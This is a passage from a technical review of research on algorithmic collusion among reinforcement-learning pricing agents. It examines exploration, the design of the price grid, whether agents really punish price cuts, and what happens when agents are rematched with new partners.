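Xu and Zhao also prove that stateless Q-learners reach the competitive price even without counterfactual updating if they never stop exploring. The proof applies to two-seller markets in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers, and to prisoner's dilemmas and some auctions. Without exploration, the agents can get stuck at any price they share. If they keep exploring, even rarely, one seller trying a different price can start a move away from any shared price above the competitive one, but leaving the competitive price requires both sellers to explore at once. If each explores in one round out of a thousand, both explore together about once in a million rounds, so in the long run the agents spend nearly all their time at the competitive price.

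The discount factor strongly affects how long the agents take to get there. Suppose a seller earns 0.5 per round and has a discount factor of 0.95, so its highest estimate is 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10. If it tries a price that earns nothing, the update formula still adds 0.95 × 10 for future profit, so the seller moves its estimate for that price towards 9.5, only 5% below the highest. With a discount factor of zero, it would move the estimate towards zero.

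Random trials therefore keep inflating the profit estimates for unprofitable low prices. When undercutting brings the sellers down to one of these prices, they earn less than estimated, and both return to higher prices. Each time this happens, the estimate falls, which brings the market closer to the competitive outcome, but the next random trial can raise it again.

Xu and Zhao approximate this process with a random walk. After each trial, the market moves one step closer to the competitive outcome with probability p, one step further away with probability q, or stays where it is. If p is larger than q, the expected number of trials to reach that outcome grows roughly in proportion to the distance. If q is larger, it grows exponentially. For a distance of 20 steps, their formula gives 180 trials when p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, but about 99,500 when the values are swapped. A higher discount factor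 increases the distance and reduces p relative to q. In their simulations, the time needed grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose.

Real markets may not stay the same long enough for agents to reach the long-run result. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, Xu and Zhao's agents needed more than 10,000 trials to reach it at a discount factor of 0.95, even when every trial was the best possible reply to the rival. If agents made one trial every 100 rounds, this would take a million rounds, which is nearly two years with a new bid every minute or 114 years with one every hour. Costs, products and competitors would probably change before then. In most pricing experiments, exploration also fades out, so the agents can settle on a high price before they reach the long-run result.

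The process is much faster if at least one seller avoids trying unprofitable prices, but that seller would need to know which prices those are. Softmax (or Boltzmann) exploration, which the proof excludes, can make matters worse. Agents using it seldom try prices with low estimates, so those at a high price rarely test the competitive prices they have already rejected.

### Locking in a price by chance

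Agents can also settle on a high price because they never tried a lower one. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this happens with positive probability when Q-learners explore for a limited time and then always take the action with the highest estimate. The firms in the paper are not stateless, since they see last round's prices, but the proof doesn't depend on them using those prices to punish each other.

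In one version, every estimate starts at zero and firms use softmax exploration. Suppose they all happen to charge the same high price in every exploratory round. That price earns a profit, so its estimate rises above zero, while the estimates for lower prices stay at zero. When exploration ends, the firms keep charging the high price forever.

Chica and colleagues get their lower bound on the probability of lock-in from this single sequence, which is very unlikely. With two firms and 15 prices, the chance that both choose a given price in the first round alone is 1 in 225. The actual probability may be much higher, because other sequences can also lead to lock-in. But the argument works for any profitable price, including the competitive one, so it shows only that high prices can emerge this way, not that they tend to.

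### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Some pricing software estimates a demand curve instead of keeping a separate estimate for each price. If it ignores rivals' prices, it can't retaliate, but it can misjudge demand. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) study sellers that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, choose the price that would maximise revenue, and add a small random change to it to keep learning.

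In one example, a seller's expected sales are 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08. If the two sellers' prices vary independently, a seller correctly finds that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit. If the two prices always rise and fall by the same amount, its sales fall by only 0.6 units, because the rival's increase sends some customers back. Each seller then underestimates how much buyers respond to its own price and charges more, until both reach the monopoly price.

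Hansen, Misra and Pai's result has a similar explanation. Their agents used the Upper Confidence Bound algorithm, which favours rarely tried actions instead of experimenting at random. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, the agents' experiments became coordinated, and this sustained the high prices.

Wu and Zeevi find that the outcome depends on how long sellers keep experimenting. When sellers made smaller random price changes over time, one simulated market ended near the competitive price, another near the monopoly price and a third in between. When the random changes don't shrink, prices converge to the competitive level, but sellers keep losing some revenue to the experiments.

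A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its demand estimate earns more than one that ignores them, so sellers have a reason to switch. If all sellers switch, the market becomes competitive. This result assumes that demand is linear and doesn't change over time, and that sellers maximise only the current round's revenue. Such sellers use rivals' prices to estimate demand. The agents in the Calvano market have similar information, but they can also use it to respond to a price cut.

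### Is removing memory enough?

Removing agents' memory does not by itself reliably prevent high prices. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price game, the low price is the only equilibrium when agents have no memory, but learning agents may take a very long time to reach an equilibrium or never get there.

Firms also have little reason to choose settings that prevent high prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models two stateless Q-learners whose owners choose how often the agents explore, to maximize long-run average profit. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this choice, both owners earn more than they would by competing.

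The proof depends on owners being able to turn off their agents' exploration. If one agent never explores and its rival does, both learn the competitive price, but the non-exploring agent earns more than the competitive profit because it gains customers when the rival occasionally tries a higher price. If neither explores, some starting estimates lead both to stay at a high price, so on average they also earn more than the competitive profit. An owner earning no more than the competitive profit could therefore always do better by turning exploration off.

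Conjeaud also simulated a market similar to Calvano and colleagues', with 15 prices and constant exploration rates. Some pairs of rates produced profits well above what the price grid alone would explain, so the near-competitive result for stateless agents in that market depends on how they explore. He found an equilibrium without exploration and another in which rivalry led both owners to choose more exploration than would maximise their joint profit. This weakened coordination but did not eliminate it.

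Removing memory is more useful when combined with counterfactual updating. Asker and colleagues found that, under counterfactual updating, agents that remember the last round's prices and value future profit still charge more than the competitive price, though much less than when they update only their estimate for the price they charged. When agents had no memory and did not value future profit, exact counterfactual updating brought prices down to the competitive level. A rule that required sellers to remove memory and use counterfactual updating would limit retaliation and correct the mistaken estimates. The version of counterfactual updating based on downward-sloping demand would achieve most of this using only the seller's own sales and costs.

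## How do the number and range of available prices change the result?

An agent can charge only the prices its designer has listed. In the Calvano market the list has 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Shifting or stretching this range changes how much agents earn before they have learned anything. Dividing the same range into smaller steps gives a table-based agent many more entries to learn, and in some markets it also changes how much a seller gains by undercutting its rival.

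### What random prices earn on different ranges

Q-learners begin by choosing at random, so the profit from random prices is the baseline for everything they learn later. Den Boer and colleagues calculated it for several lists of 15 prices, keeping demand and costs the same:

| Range of prices | Average price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.428 to 1.970 (standard) | 1.699 | 0.2799 | 0.50 |
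| 1.059 to 1.887 (centred on the competitive price) | 1.473 | 0.1723 | −0.44 |
| 1.021 to 1.925 (centred, but slightly wider) | 1.473 | 0.1645 | −0.51 |
| 1.021 to 2.377 (standard, stretched both ways) | 1.699 | 0.1916 | −0.27 |

On the first centred range, the profit gain is (0.1723 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or −0.44, compared with 0.50 on the standard range, even though the sellers behave identically on both ranges and have learned nothing on either.

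The stretched range in the bottom row has the same average price as the standard one, so random pricing has a price index of 0.5 on both. But on the stretched range, sellers that price at random earn 14% less than they would by competing, because a seller that charges 2.38 sells very little and one that charges 1.02 makes only 0.02 on each sale. When prices are widely scattered, sellers can therefore look half-successful at colluding on a price index even though they would earn more by competing.

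For a seller with a discount factor of 0.95, this baseline accounts for nearly all of the discounted profit. Almost all of that profit comes from the first 165 rounds, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that a Q-learner picks its price at random in more than 164 of them on average. Whether the seller appears to earn more than it would under competition therefore depends on the range of prices its designer chose.

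The range still matters when sellers are much more patient. With a discount factor of 0.9999, about 84,500 rounds count towards a seller's objective. Based on discounted profit over those rounds, two Q-learners scored 0.49 with the standard range and −0.49 with the wider, centred one. Den Boer and colleagues also tested Exp3, a learning rule that gradually favours prices that have earned more and keeps no record of the rival's prices. Two Exp3 sellers scored 0.37 with the standard range, which on its own could be mistaken for learned collusion, but −0.05 with the centred one.

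Den Boer and colleagues reasonably object that, in the standard market, there is no obvious reason for two firms to both choose a price range that lies mostly above the competitive price, unless they already knew demand or intended to overcharge. But a firm that copied its range from its own past prices could end up with a similar one if those prices were already high.

### Does the range still matter after learning?

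The range has a smaller effect on the prices that agents settle on. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list of available prices in both directions, the result changed little, because the agents never settled on the very low or very high prices. When they extended it only downwards, to just below cost, the profit gain fell from 85% but stayed above 60%.

This is good evidence that the high final prices do not simply reflect the standard range. Choosing prices at random from the extended list would earn less than competition, so a final gain above 60% must come from learning. Calvano and colleagues take the fall from 85% as a sign that the outcome depends on the agents' history. The low prices affect that history even though neither agent ends up charging them. While both agents explore, each often faces a rival charging close to cost, which makes high prices look less profitable than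 they did on the standard list.

The range of prices matters more when learning goes badly. Q-learning works poorly when the discount factor is very close to 1, and den Boer and colleagues found that final profit gains declined in that case. The gains stayed between 70% and 90% on the standard price list, but fell much further on a list centred on the competitive price. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the choice of list had kept profit gains high on the standard list.

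### Rounding the competitive price

The standard list does not include the exact competitive price, 1.473. The nearest prices on the list are 1.466 and 1.505. The profit gain is about −2% when two sellers both charge 1.466 and about 12% when they both charge 1.505.

The demand formula implies that both are equilibria of a single round on this list. For example, if both sellers charge 1.505, each earns 0.2363, and a seller that alone dropped its price to 1.466 would earn 0.2362. Sellers can therefore score 12% while competing as hard as the list allows. The list also omits the monopoly price, but this has little effect because profit barely changes near its maximum.

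With 100 prices over the same range, the next price above the competitive one is 1.477, and two sellers charging it would have a profit gain of only 1.5%. So a finer grid can lower competitive sellers' profit gain by about ten percentage points just by rounding prices less.

### More prices without more training

Adding a third price to den Boer and colleagues' two-price game would raise the number of strategy pairs from 256 to 387,420,489, so the evidence on finer price grids comes mostly from simulations.

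Calvano and colleagues expected that more prices might cause misunderstandings between agents that cannot communicate. They raised the number from 15 to 100 over the same range, and the profit gain fell from 85% to 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a much steeper decline. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents at each of four grid sizes, always for 2 million steps:

| Prices | Table entries | Steps per entry | Price index | Profit gain if both charged that average price |
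|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The results disagree partly because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report a price index rather than a profit gain. The right-hand column shows their index converted to a profit gain using the demand formula. At 100 prices, this raises their figure from 0.24 to 0.37, still far below 0.70.

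Differences in training probably explain the rest of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped every run after 2 million steps and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 steps. Calvano and colleagues let each run continue until the agents' preferred prices had stopped changing, up to a limit of a billion rounds. On a 100-price grid, preferred prices have to stop changing in all 10,000 states, so their agents may have had far more time to learn.

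Calvano and colleagues kept the same exploration schedule when they increased the number of prices from 15 to 100, so the average number of random choices fell from 74 per entry to one for every four entries. They note that reaching the same level of learning would take more experimentation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the decline in their own results in a similar way. As exploration fades, agents keep returning to a small set of price pairs, and the rest of the table stays close to its starting values. More prices mean more states to cover with the same exploration, so coordination should weaken. The data fit this explanation well. But if it is right, the sweep measures what happens when agents have too little training for the size of their table, not how much they would coordinate on a fine grid if properly trained.

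Agents would need about 593 million steps with 100 prices and 4.7 billion with 200 to match the 593 steps per entry of the 15-price runs. A single run of 10 million steps on the 15-price grid ended with an index of 0.64, which suggests that more training would not change the 15-price result much, although one run is weak evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not report longer runs on the finer grids.

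Their 15-price figures are also slightly inconsistent. The sweep gives an average index of 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.13, whereas their main experiment, also with 1,024 pairs and 2 million steps, gives 0.668 and 0.184. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference across so many pairs, so some setting probably differed. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with the finer grids.

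### What the sellers on the finest grids may be doing

An index of 0.23 is still above the competitive level, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that prices remain too high even on the finest grid. But the results vary surprisingly little on the finer grids, where the standard deviation across pairs is less than 0.003 with 100 or 200 prices, compared with 0.13 with 15. Agents that had coordinated by trial and error would probably reach different prices in different runs, as they do on the 15-price grid.

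One price would explain this uniformity. Den Boer and colleagues' best reply to a rival that prices entirely at random, 1.583, is a price index of 0.243. Neither paper compares this price with the results of the sweep, but the demand formula makes the comparison easy:

| Prices | Index of the best price against a random rival | Index in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.243 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.243 | 0.33 |
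| 100 | 0.239 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.232 | 0.23 |

The two columns agree to two decimal places on the two finest grids. Both also fall slightly from 100 to 200 prices, and in the calculation this fall comes entirely from rounding to the nearest available price.

The agents' starting values may explain the agreement. Calvano and colleagues start each entry in the table at the long-run profit the agent would earn if its rival priced at random forever. In any state where the agent has learned nothing, the highest entry is therefore the one for a price of 1.58. If the agents in the sweep started from the same values, those with 200 prices would mostly have charged the price with the highest starting value.

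Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not state their starting values, so this remains a hypothesis. Untouched starting values also can't fully explain the result, because agents keep updating the table entries they use. A seller charging 1.58 earns about 0.31 a round against a rival that prices at random, but only 0.266 against a rival that also charges 1.58. Its estimate for 1.58 should therefore fall in the states it visits most, and it should start trying other prices.

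A designer could test the hypothesis by extending a fine grid down to the unit cost of 1. The best price against a random rival would then fall to about 1.53, or an index of 0.13, and agents with too little training should end up near 0.13 instead of 0.23. If they stayed near 0.23, something other than the starting values would have to explain the result.

Sellers can reach a price of 1.58 without coordinating, so a price index of 0.23 or 0.24 in this market is very weak evidence of collusion, even though buyers pay about 7% more than the competitive price. A price of 1.58 is not a competitive equilibrium, because a seller whose rival charges 1.58 could earn about 1.4% more by charging 1.52.

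The same starting values may help explain how Calvano and colleagues' agents reached 70% with so little random exploration. An agent that keeps earning less than its table predicts will move on to prices it hasn't tried, even without random exploration. It has less reason to move once it earns about 0.31 a round, as each of two sellers does when both charge about 1.74 (a profit gain of 0.8). In a more extreme version, Calvano and colleagues set every starting value very high and turned off random exploration, and their agents learned to collude almost perfectly.

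On the 15-price grid, the profit gain stayed well above 70% even when Calvano and colleagues chose starting values that assumed a competitive rival, so high starting values are not the only cause of high prices. But starting values could matter much more on a grid of 100 prices, where random exploration reaches only a fraction of the table. A fair comparison of grid sizes would therefore have to vary the starting values too.

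### When a smaller step makes undercutting more profitable

So far the number of prices has mattered mainly through its effect on learning. A finer grid also lets a seller undercut its rival by a smaller amount, but in the Calvano market this barely changes the incentive to cut prices. The two products are not identical, so a seller that undercuts by a tiny amount gains only a few customers. If the rival charges the monopoly price, the most profitable reply is 1.662. The 15-price grid already includes 1.660, which earns practically the same profit, about 0.412.

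Incentives change much more when products are identical and the cheaper seller serves everyone. In Klein's seven-price market, two sellers who share the market at a price of 1/6 earn 0.069 each, and the only lower price is zero, which earns nothing. With 13 prices, a seller could drop from 1/6 to 1/12 and earn 0.076 by serving the whole market. In a single round, undercutting would then continue down to 1/12, where each seller earns 0.038. With 25 prices, it would continue down to 1/24, so the competitive price depends on the size of the step between prices.

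In the simulations in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein's agents could learn collusive equilibria when there were few prices. As he added prices, they increasingly ended in asymmetric cycles, in which the two sellers do not move in the same way and prices remain above the competitive level, rather than simply falling as this arithmetic suggests. The cycles may become more common because a seller gives up less on each sale when it undercuts by a smaller step. Buyers benefit only partly from this change, since a seller still has to restart each cycle at a high price.

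Financial exchanges set a minimum step between quoted prices, called the tick size. Market makers are dealers who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, earning the difference. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, study market-making algorithms that learn. They replace the random learning process with a system of differential equations that describes its long-run behaviour. They prove that, for a class of symmetric two-player games, many learning algorithms end up at equilibria of the one-round game.

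The tick size affects which equilibria are available. Suppose two dealers both sell a share for 5 cents more than it is worth and split the orders, so each makes 2.5 cents per order on average. If the tick is 5 cents, a dealer can undercut only by giving up its whole margin. If the tick is 1 cent, a dealer can charge 4 cents over the share's value and win every order. Its rival can then go to 3 cents, and the first dealer still gains by cutting to 2. Once both charge 2 cents, each makes 1 cent per order on average, the same as it would make by winning every order at 1 cent, so neither gains by undercutting again.

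Cartea and colleagues find that the algorithms tacitly collude and that a large tick obstructs competition. A smaller tick lowers trading costs for the dealers' customers, but the algorithms take longer to reach an equilibrium. In the example, no price cut is profitable with a 5-cent tick, whereas a 1-cent tick leads to a series of profitable cuts, each of which learning algorithms have to discover.

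Evidence from real exchanges supports part of this, although it concerns trading in general, not learning algorithms. *Tick Size Wars* reports that when competing exchanges set smaller ticks than the Oslo Stock Exchange, they immediately took trading away from exchanges that kept larger ticks. Trading costs fell, and traders offered to buy and sell larger quantities. The improvement was strongest for shares where the old tick had kept the gap between buying and selling prices from narrowing.

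A tick can also be too small. Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022), in *When Bigger is Better*, argue that economically insignificant ticks encourage undercutting and harm market quality. If traders can get ahead of an offer by improving it by almost nothing, others have little reason to post good offers. More undercutting therefore does not always benefit the people on the other side of the trade.

Even where undercutting is very profitable, agents have to discover that it is. Asker and colleagues' stateless agents had 100 prices to choose from and still settled on prices far above the competitive level. A smaller step between prices changes what a well-informed seller would do, but agents that have stopped trying lower prices will not discover that undercutting is profitable.

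### Agents that can charge any price

A Q-learner estimates the value of each price separately. Updating its estimate for 1.58 doesn't change its estimate for 1.59, which is why a finer grid needs so much training. Agents built on neural networks don't have this problem, because a network can estimate the value of every price in a range with a single formula. When the agent adjusts that formula after one round, its estimates for nearby prices change as well.

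Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested such agents in the Calvano market. They could charge any price between the standard minimum and maximum, and their state was again the pair of prices from the previous round. He used soft actor-critic, a method with two kinds of network. The critic estimates how profitable each price is in each state. The actor draws a price at random from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the state, so it can experiment widely in unfamiliar states and very little in familiar ones. The agents' objective was to maximise average profit per round, with no discounting of future profit.

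In 100 runs of 50,000 rounds, profits first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%, with about one run in ten ending above 50%. The average is below the 40% that Frick gives for uniform random pricing and the 50% that den Boer and colleagues calculated for the 15-price grid. If these agents learned to coordinate, most did so at fairly low prices.

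Frick therefore also tested whether a seller could profit from a price cut. He stopped the agents' learning, let prices settle for 50 rounds, and then forced one agent to charge the price that would maximize its profit that round, given its rival's last price. Afterwards, he let both agents continue and compared discounted profits with what they would have been without the cut. The cut failed to increase profits in 36% of tests and raised them by at most about 1% in the rest.

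The 36% is hard to interpret because some agents will pass the test without punishing anyone, just because their prices are nearly competitive. At the exact competitive price, a seller's best reply is the price it already charges, so the forced "cut" changes nothing and can't be profitable. After only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the price cuts were already unprofitable. The share fell to 29% after 30,000 rounds, then rose to 36%. Frick finds that agents with higher profits pass somewhat more often, but the correlation is only 0.20.

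The speed of learning is the more important result. Calvano and colleagues' agents needed around a million rounds in a market with only 15 prices. Frick's agents could choose from a continuous range, and within 50,000 rounds some reached high prices at which cutting the price for one round was unprofitable. That is still about six years if prices change once an hour, but it is much faster than an agent using a table could learn with even a moderately fine grid of prices.

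Proximal policy optimisation, another network-based method, was faster still, with profit gains passing 80% in about 5,000 rounds. Frick reports that these agents charged high prices whatever their rival had done, so a competitor could have exploited them by undercutting. But as long as both sellers used the method, buyers would have paid well above the competitive price, even though prices were not restricted to a grid.

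In a market with differentiated products, a finer grid protects buyers mainly against table-based agents that learn while they trade. At one price change per minute, these agents would need more than a thousand years to train as thoroughly on a 100-price grid as on a 15-price grid. The delay matters much less in a simulator. Calvano and colleagues report that one of their training sessions takes a few seconds of computing time, so a firm could run one several hundred times as long, or avoid the problem by switching to a neural network. Where products are identical, smaller price steps have a more lasting effect, because they make undercutting profitable at prices where it otherwise would not be.

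## Do the agents learn to punish, or only to return to the same prices?

Calvano and colleagues tested whether a reward-punishment scheme kept prices high. They let each pair of Q-learners settle on its final prices, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The other seller kept following its learned strategy, and the seller that had cut returned to its own learned strategy in the next round.

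On average, the rival lowered its price in the following round. Both prices then rose back to their previous levels, usually within five to seven rounds.

In pairs that had settled at a price of 1.78, each seller earns 0.322 a round by the demand formula. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns 0.354, a gain of 0.03. In the next round, the rival charges about 1.54 and the seller that cut charges about 1.55. That round alone reduces the seller's discounted profit by 0.07. Over the whole episode, a cut reduced discounted profit by 3–4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

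Calvano and colleagues give other reasons to call this punishment. In about half of their sessions, each seller's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path they followed, and across all sessions the average shortfall from a best reply was only 0.2% of profit. Settings of the learning parameters that produced harsher responses also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. When the forced cut was small, such as from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers dropped much further in the next round, to about 1.55. They argue that punishment would produce this overshoot and a drift back to the resting point would not.

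Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish genuine collusion, in which retaliation makes price cuts unprofitable, from spurious collusion, in which sellers miss a chance to earn more. They simulated two sellers of identical products and compared two ways of exploring. When agents started with unrealistically high estimates of every price's value, as in Asker and colleagues' experiments, prices ended high even if the agents had no memory or hardly valued the future. When agents explored at random instead, those without memory almost always ended at the lowest price above cost. Those with one round of memory charged high prices only if they were patient, and these patient agents punished forced price cuts. This is good evidence that memory and patience affect the prices randomly exploring agents reach, but it doesn't establish what the agents use their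 memory for.

The pattern is easy to reproduce. Schildknecht (2026) replicated the price war and the return in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the rival cut its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, and both sellers went back to their old pattern in 1,006. Frick reports the same response for his neural-network agents in every run he kept, but he excluded runs in which the forced cut was profitable. In the remaining runs the rival almost had to respond, because a cut chosen to maximise that round's profit would otherwise have been profitable overall.

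### The same pattern without an equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues use the two-price market to show that two sellers can produce this pattern even when one of them could easily earn more. In the strategy names, C is the high price and D is the low one, and the four letters follow the order of the columns.

| | After both charged high | After only the rival cut | After only the seller cut | After both charged low |
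|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 (CCDC) | high | high | low | high |
| Seller 2 (CDCC) | high | low | high | high |

Suppose both sellers are charging the high price and a researcher forces seller 1 to cut its price. Both charge the low price in the next round and return to the high price in the round after. As under win-stay-lose-shift, the cut is unprofitable for seller 1 if its discount factor is above 0.265. This pattern looks just like a reward-punishment scheme.

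But seller 1 never responds when seller 2 cuts. Seller 2 could charge the low price forever and earn 0.3679 a round instead of 0.3375, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. In this example, a separate test that forced seller 2 to cut would have revealed the problem. With 15 prices, far more deviations are possible, and den Boer and colleagues recommend testing permanent price cuts and rises too. They also object that Calvano and colleagues reported mostly averages, which could hide runs with different responses. The counts from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso largely resolve that objection, at least for the replication.

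### Agents also respond to price rises

A seller has no reason to punish a rival for raising its price. If two sellers are at 1.78 and one goes up to the monopoly price, the demand formula implies that the one that moved loses 19% of its profit for that round while the other earns 23% more. Yet Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow price rises as well as cuts. Some of their agents even settled on outcomes that were worse for them than competing, and punished moves away from those outcomes.

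Calvano and colleagues reply that this is still genuine collusion, because grim trigger also responds to any departure from the agreed prices, including a rise. They are right, but they admit it is puzzling that agents would learn such a response by trial and error.

A rival might also lower its price because that is often the best reply to a cheaper competitor. In the Calvano market, the best one-round reply to a price of 1.60 is about 1.53, almost exactly what rivals charged after a forced cut. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) estimates that, in its own experiments, ordinary best replies account for a third to a half of the raw response when the rival can see the cut.

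Best replies can't explain all the price responses in the Calvano market, though. The best reply to a cut to 1.43 is 1.46, and the best reply to a cut to 1.74 is 1.59, but rivals that had been charging 1.78 lowered their prices to about 1.54 in both cases. After a forced rise to the monopoly price, the prices of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents fell to about 1.51, whereas the best reply would have been 1.66.

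These agents may simply charge a fairly low price in almost any unfamiliar situation. Most entries in their tables date from the early random exploration, when the most profitable price was 1.58, so an agent pushed out of its usual state may charge a price near that, whatever pushed it there. This would explain the overshooting and the similar responses to small cuts, large cuts and rises. But this hypothesis may be only part of the explanation, because the observed prices are somewhat lower than 1.58.

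### Why prices come back

Once two sellers have stopped learning and exploring, the last pair of prices determines the next pair. With 15 prices each, there are only 225 pairs, so some pair must recur within 225 rounds. From then on the sellers repeat the same sequence, so they are certain to return to some stable pattern, whatever they have learned.

The agents might not return to the pattern they left, however, because the same two tables can contain several patterns. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed each of their 1,024 pairs of agents from all 225 states. In 914 pairs (89%), every state led to the same fixed prices or cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their sessions and concluded that the agents restart cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead conclude that the return of prices is not evidence of punishment, because prices will return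 after any forced change if every state leads to the same prices or cycle. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) similarly suggests that its agents had learned only to go back to an equilibrium price after a shock.

To find out what training contributes, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of agents whose tables contained random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
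|---|---|---|
| Average number of separate patterns | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| States leading to the largest pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials returning to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Agents that had learned nothing still went back to their old prices in 70% of trials, so a return alone proves little. But training clearly had an effect, because all 225 states end in the same pattern for 89% of trained pairs, compared with a chance of about 8% if each state leads to another at random. Trained agents also returned faster and more often returned to a high price.

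Agents that really punish can also return to the same prices from every state. Under win-stay-lose-shift, one of the collusive equilibria of the two-price market, all four states lead back to high prices. The return therefore doesn't show whether the agents have learned to punish. A better test is whether a seller could profit from deviating in some other way.

### Would a better plan pay?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that the usual one-round price cut tends to be unprofitable, as it was in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the seller gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

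But a seller doesn't have to return to its learned strategy after cutting its price. It could cut again, or choose prices that lead its partner back to a high price sooner. If the partner's table is fixed, dynamic programming can find the best plan exactly. It starts with a guess at the value of each of the 225 states, finds the best price in each state given those values, updates the values and repeats until they stop changing.

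The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues' finding that half of their sessions ended in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations allow different deviations. They read Calvano and colleagues as checking whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned strategy, and only in states the pair normally visits. The original paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because letting the seller choose the best price in every later state would make the equations nonlinear. A strategy that passes the one-step check in every state is a best reply, but one that passes only in the usual states may not be, because the seller may be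 choosing badly in the others.

Shorter training accounts for part of the 17.5% gain. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain was still 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that the agents' tables were large enough to hold proper punishment rules by writing two by hand in a table of the same size. The forgiving rule charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. The permanent rule does the same, but once its own last price was competitive, it keeps charging the competitive price. Against a rival that undercut for five rounds, the forgiving rule punished for exactly five rounds and the permanent rule never stopped.

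Other parts of the audit are less convincing. The agents' reactions correlated only weakly with the best one-round reply, at 0.18 on average, but grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift don't follow that reply either. The researchers also paired agents with a scripted grim-trigger rival, and 77% undercut it within four rounds. This shows that an unfamiliar punisher didn't deter most of them, but it doesn't establish whether the agents themselves punish.

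By contrast, a separate audit, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), reports that Q-learners do learn to punish in the Calvano market, though not in a trading game. Much of this disagreement may be about what counts as punishment. The agents' responses do make the most obvious price cut unprofitable. But in nearly all of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, at least one agent could have earned more with a better plan, and the high price lasted because neither had found such a plan.

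### What happens when agents change partners?

An agent that has learned a general strategy for keeping prices high should be able to use it with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this by rematching agents after training. They turned off random exploration but let the agents keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Turning exploration back on restored the original level.

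Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the rematch with learning turned off, and the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random pairings. The two results agree well when put on the same scale, since two sellers who both charged a price with an index of 0.134 would have a profit gain of about 0.22. Agents did no better with new partners from pairs that had settled on the same price as their own. Although these agents shared a price, they did not share the responses that would return them to it.

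*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* gives more direct evidence that partners matter. In a randomised experiment, keeping the same partner raised prices in all twenty paired runs. Prices rose about as much when agents couldn't see their rivals' prices and so couldn't retaliate against a cut.

### Collusion that survives a new partner

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran rematch tests with 20 prices and unit costs from 1 to 1.7. During training, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, depending on the cost. When agents were matched with new partners that had the same cost, with learning turned off, profits fell to the competitive level on average. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, meaning each agent had learned responses that worked only with its training partner.

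They then limited each agent's state to its own last price, which reduced the states from 400 to 20. In the higher-cost settings, the agents still learned to earn well above the competitive profit, and they earned almost as much with a new partner. The price grid doesn't explain these profits, because choosing prices at random in these settings earns less than competing.

Some of this robustness follows from the design. If an agent has stopped learning and sees only its own last price, it will charge the same sequence of prices against any partner when it starts from the same price, though its profit may differ.

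Such an agent can't punish its rival, but it may still have learned to avoid price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that agents can learn "self-punishment", a scheme that keeps prices high without depending on the rival's actions. For example, after cutting its price, an agent might follow its own table through several low prices, making the cut unprofitable even though the rival never reacted. A seller that understood the market would go straight back to the high price or keep undercutting.

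These results complicate any plan to prevent collusion by hiding rivals' prices. Hiding them makes direct retaliation impossible, but it can also stop agents from depending on a particular partner, and that dependence made high prices collapse in the other rematch tests. Firms that train software in a simulator will usually face different software in the market, where high prices that depend on the training partner's responses would probably collapse. High prices that don't depend on the rival could persist.

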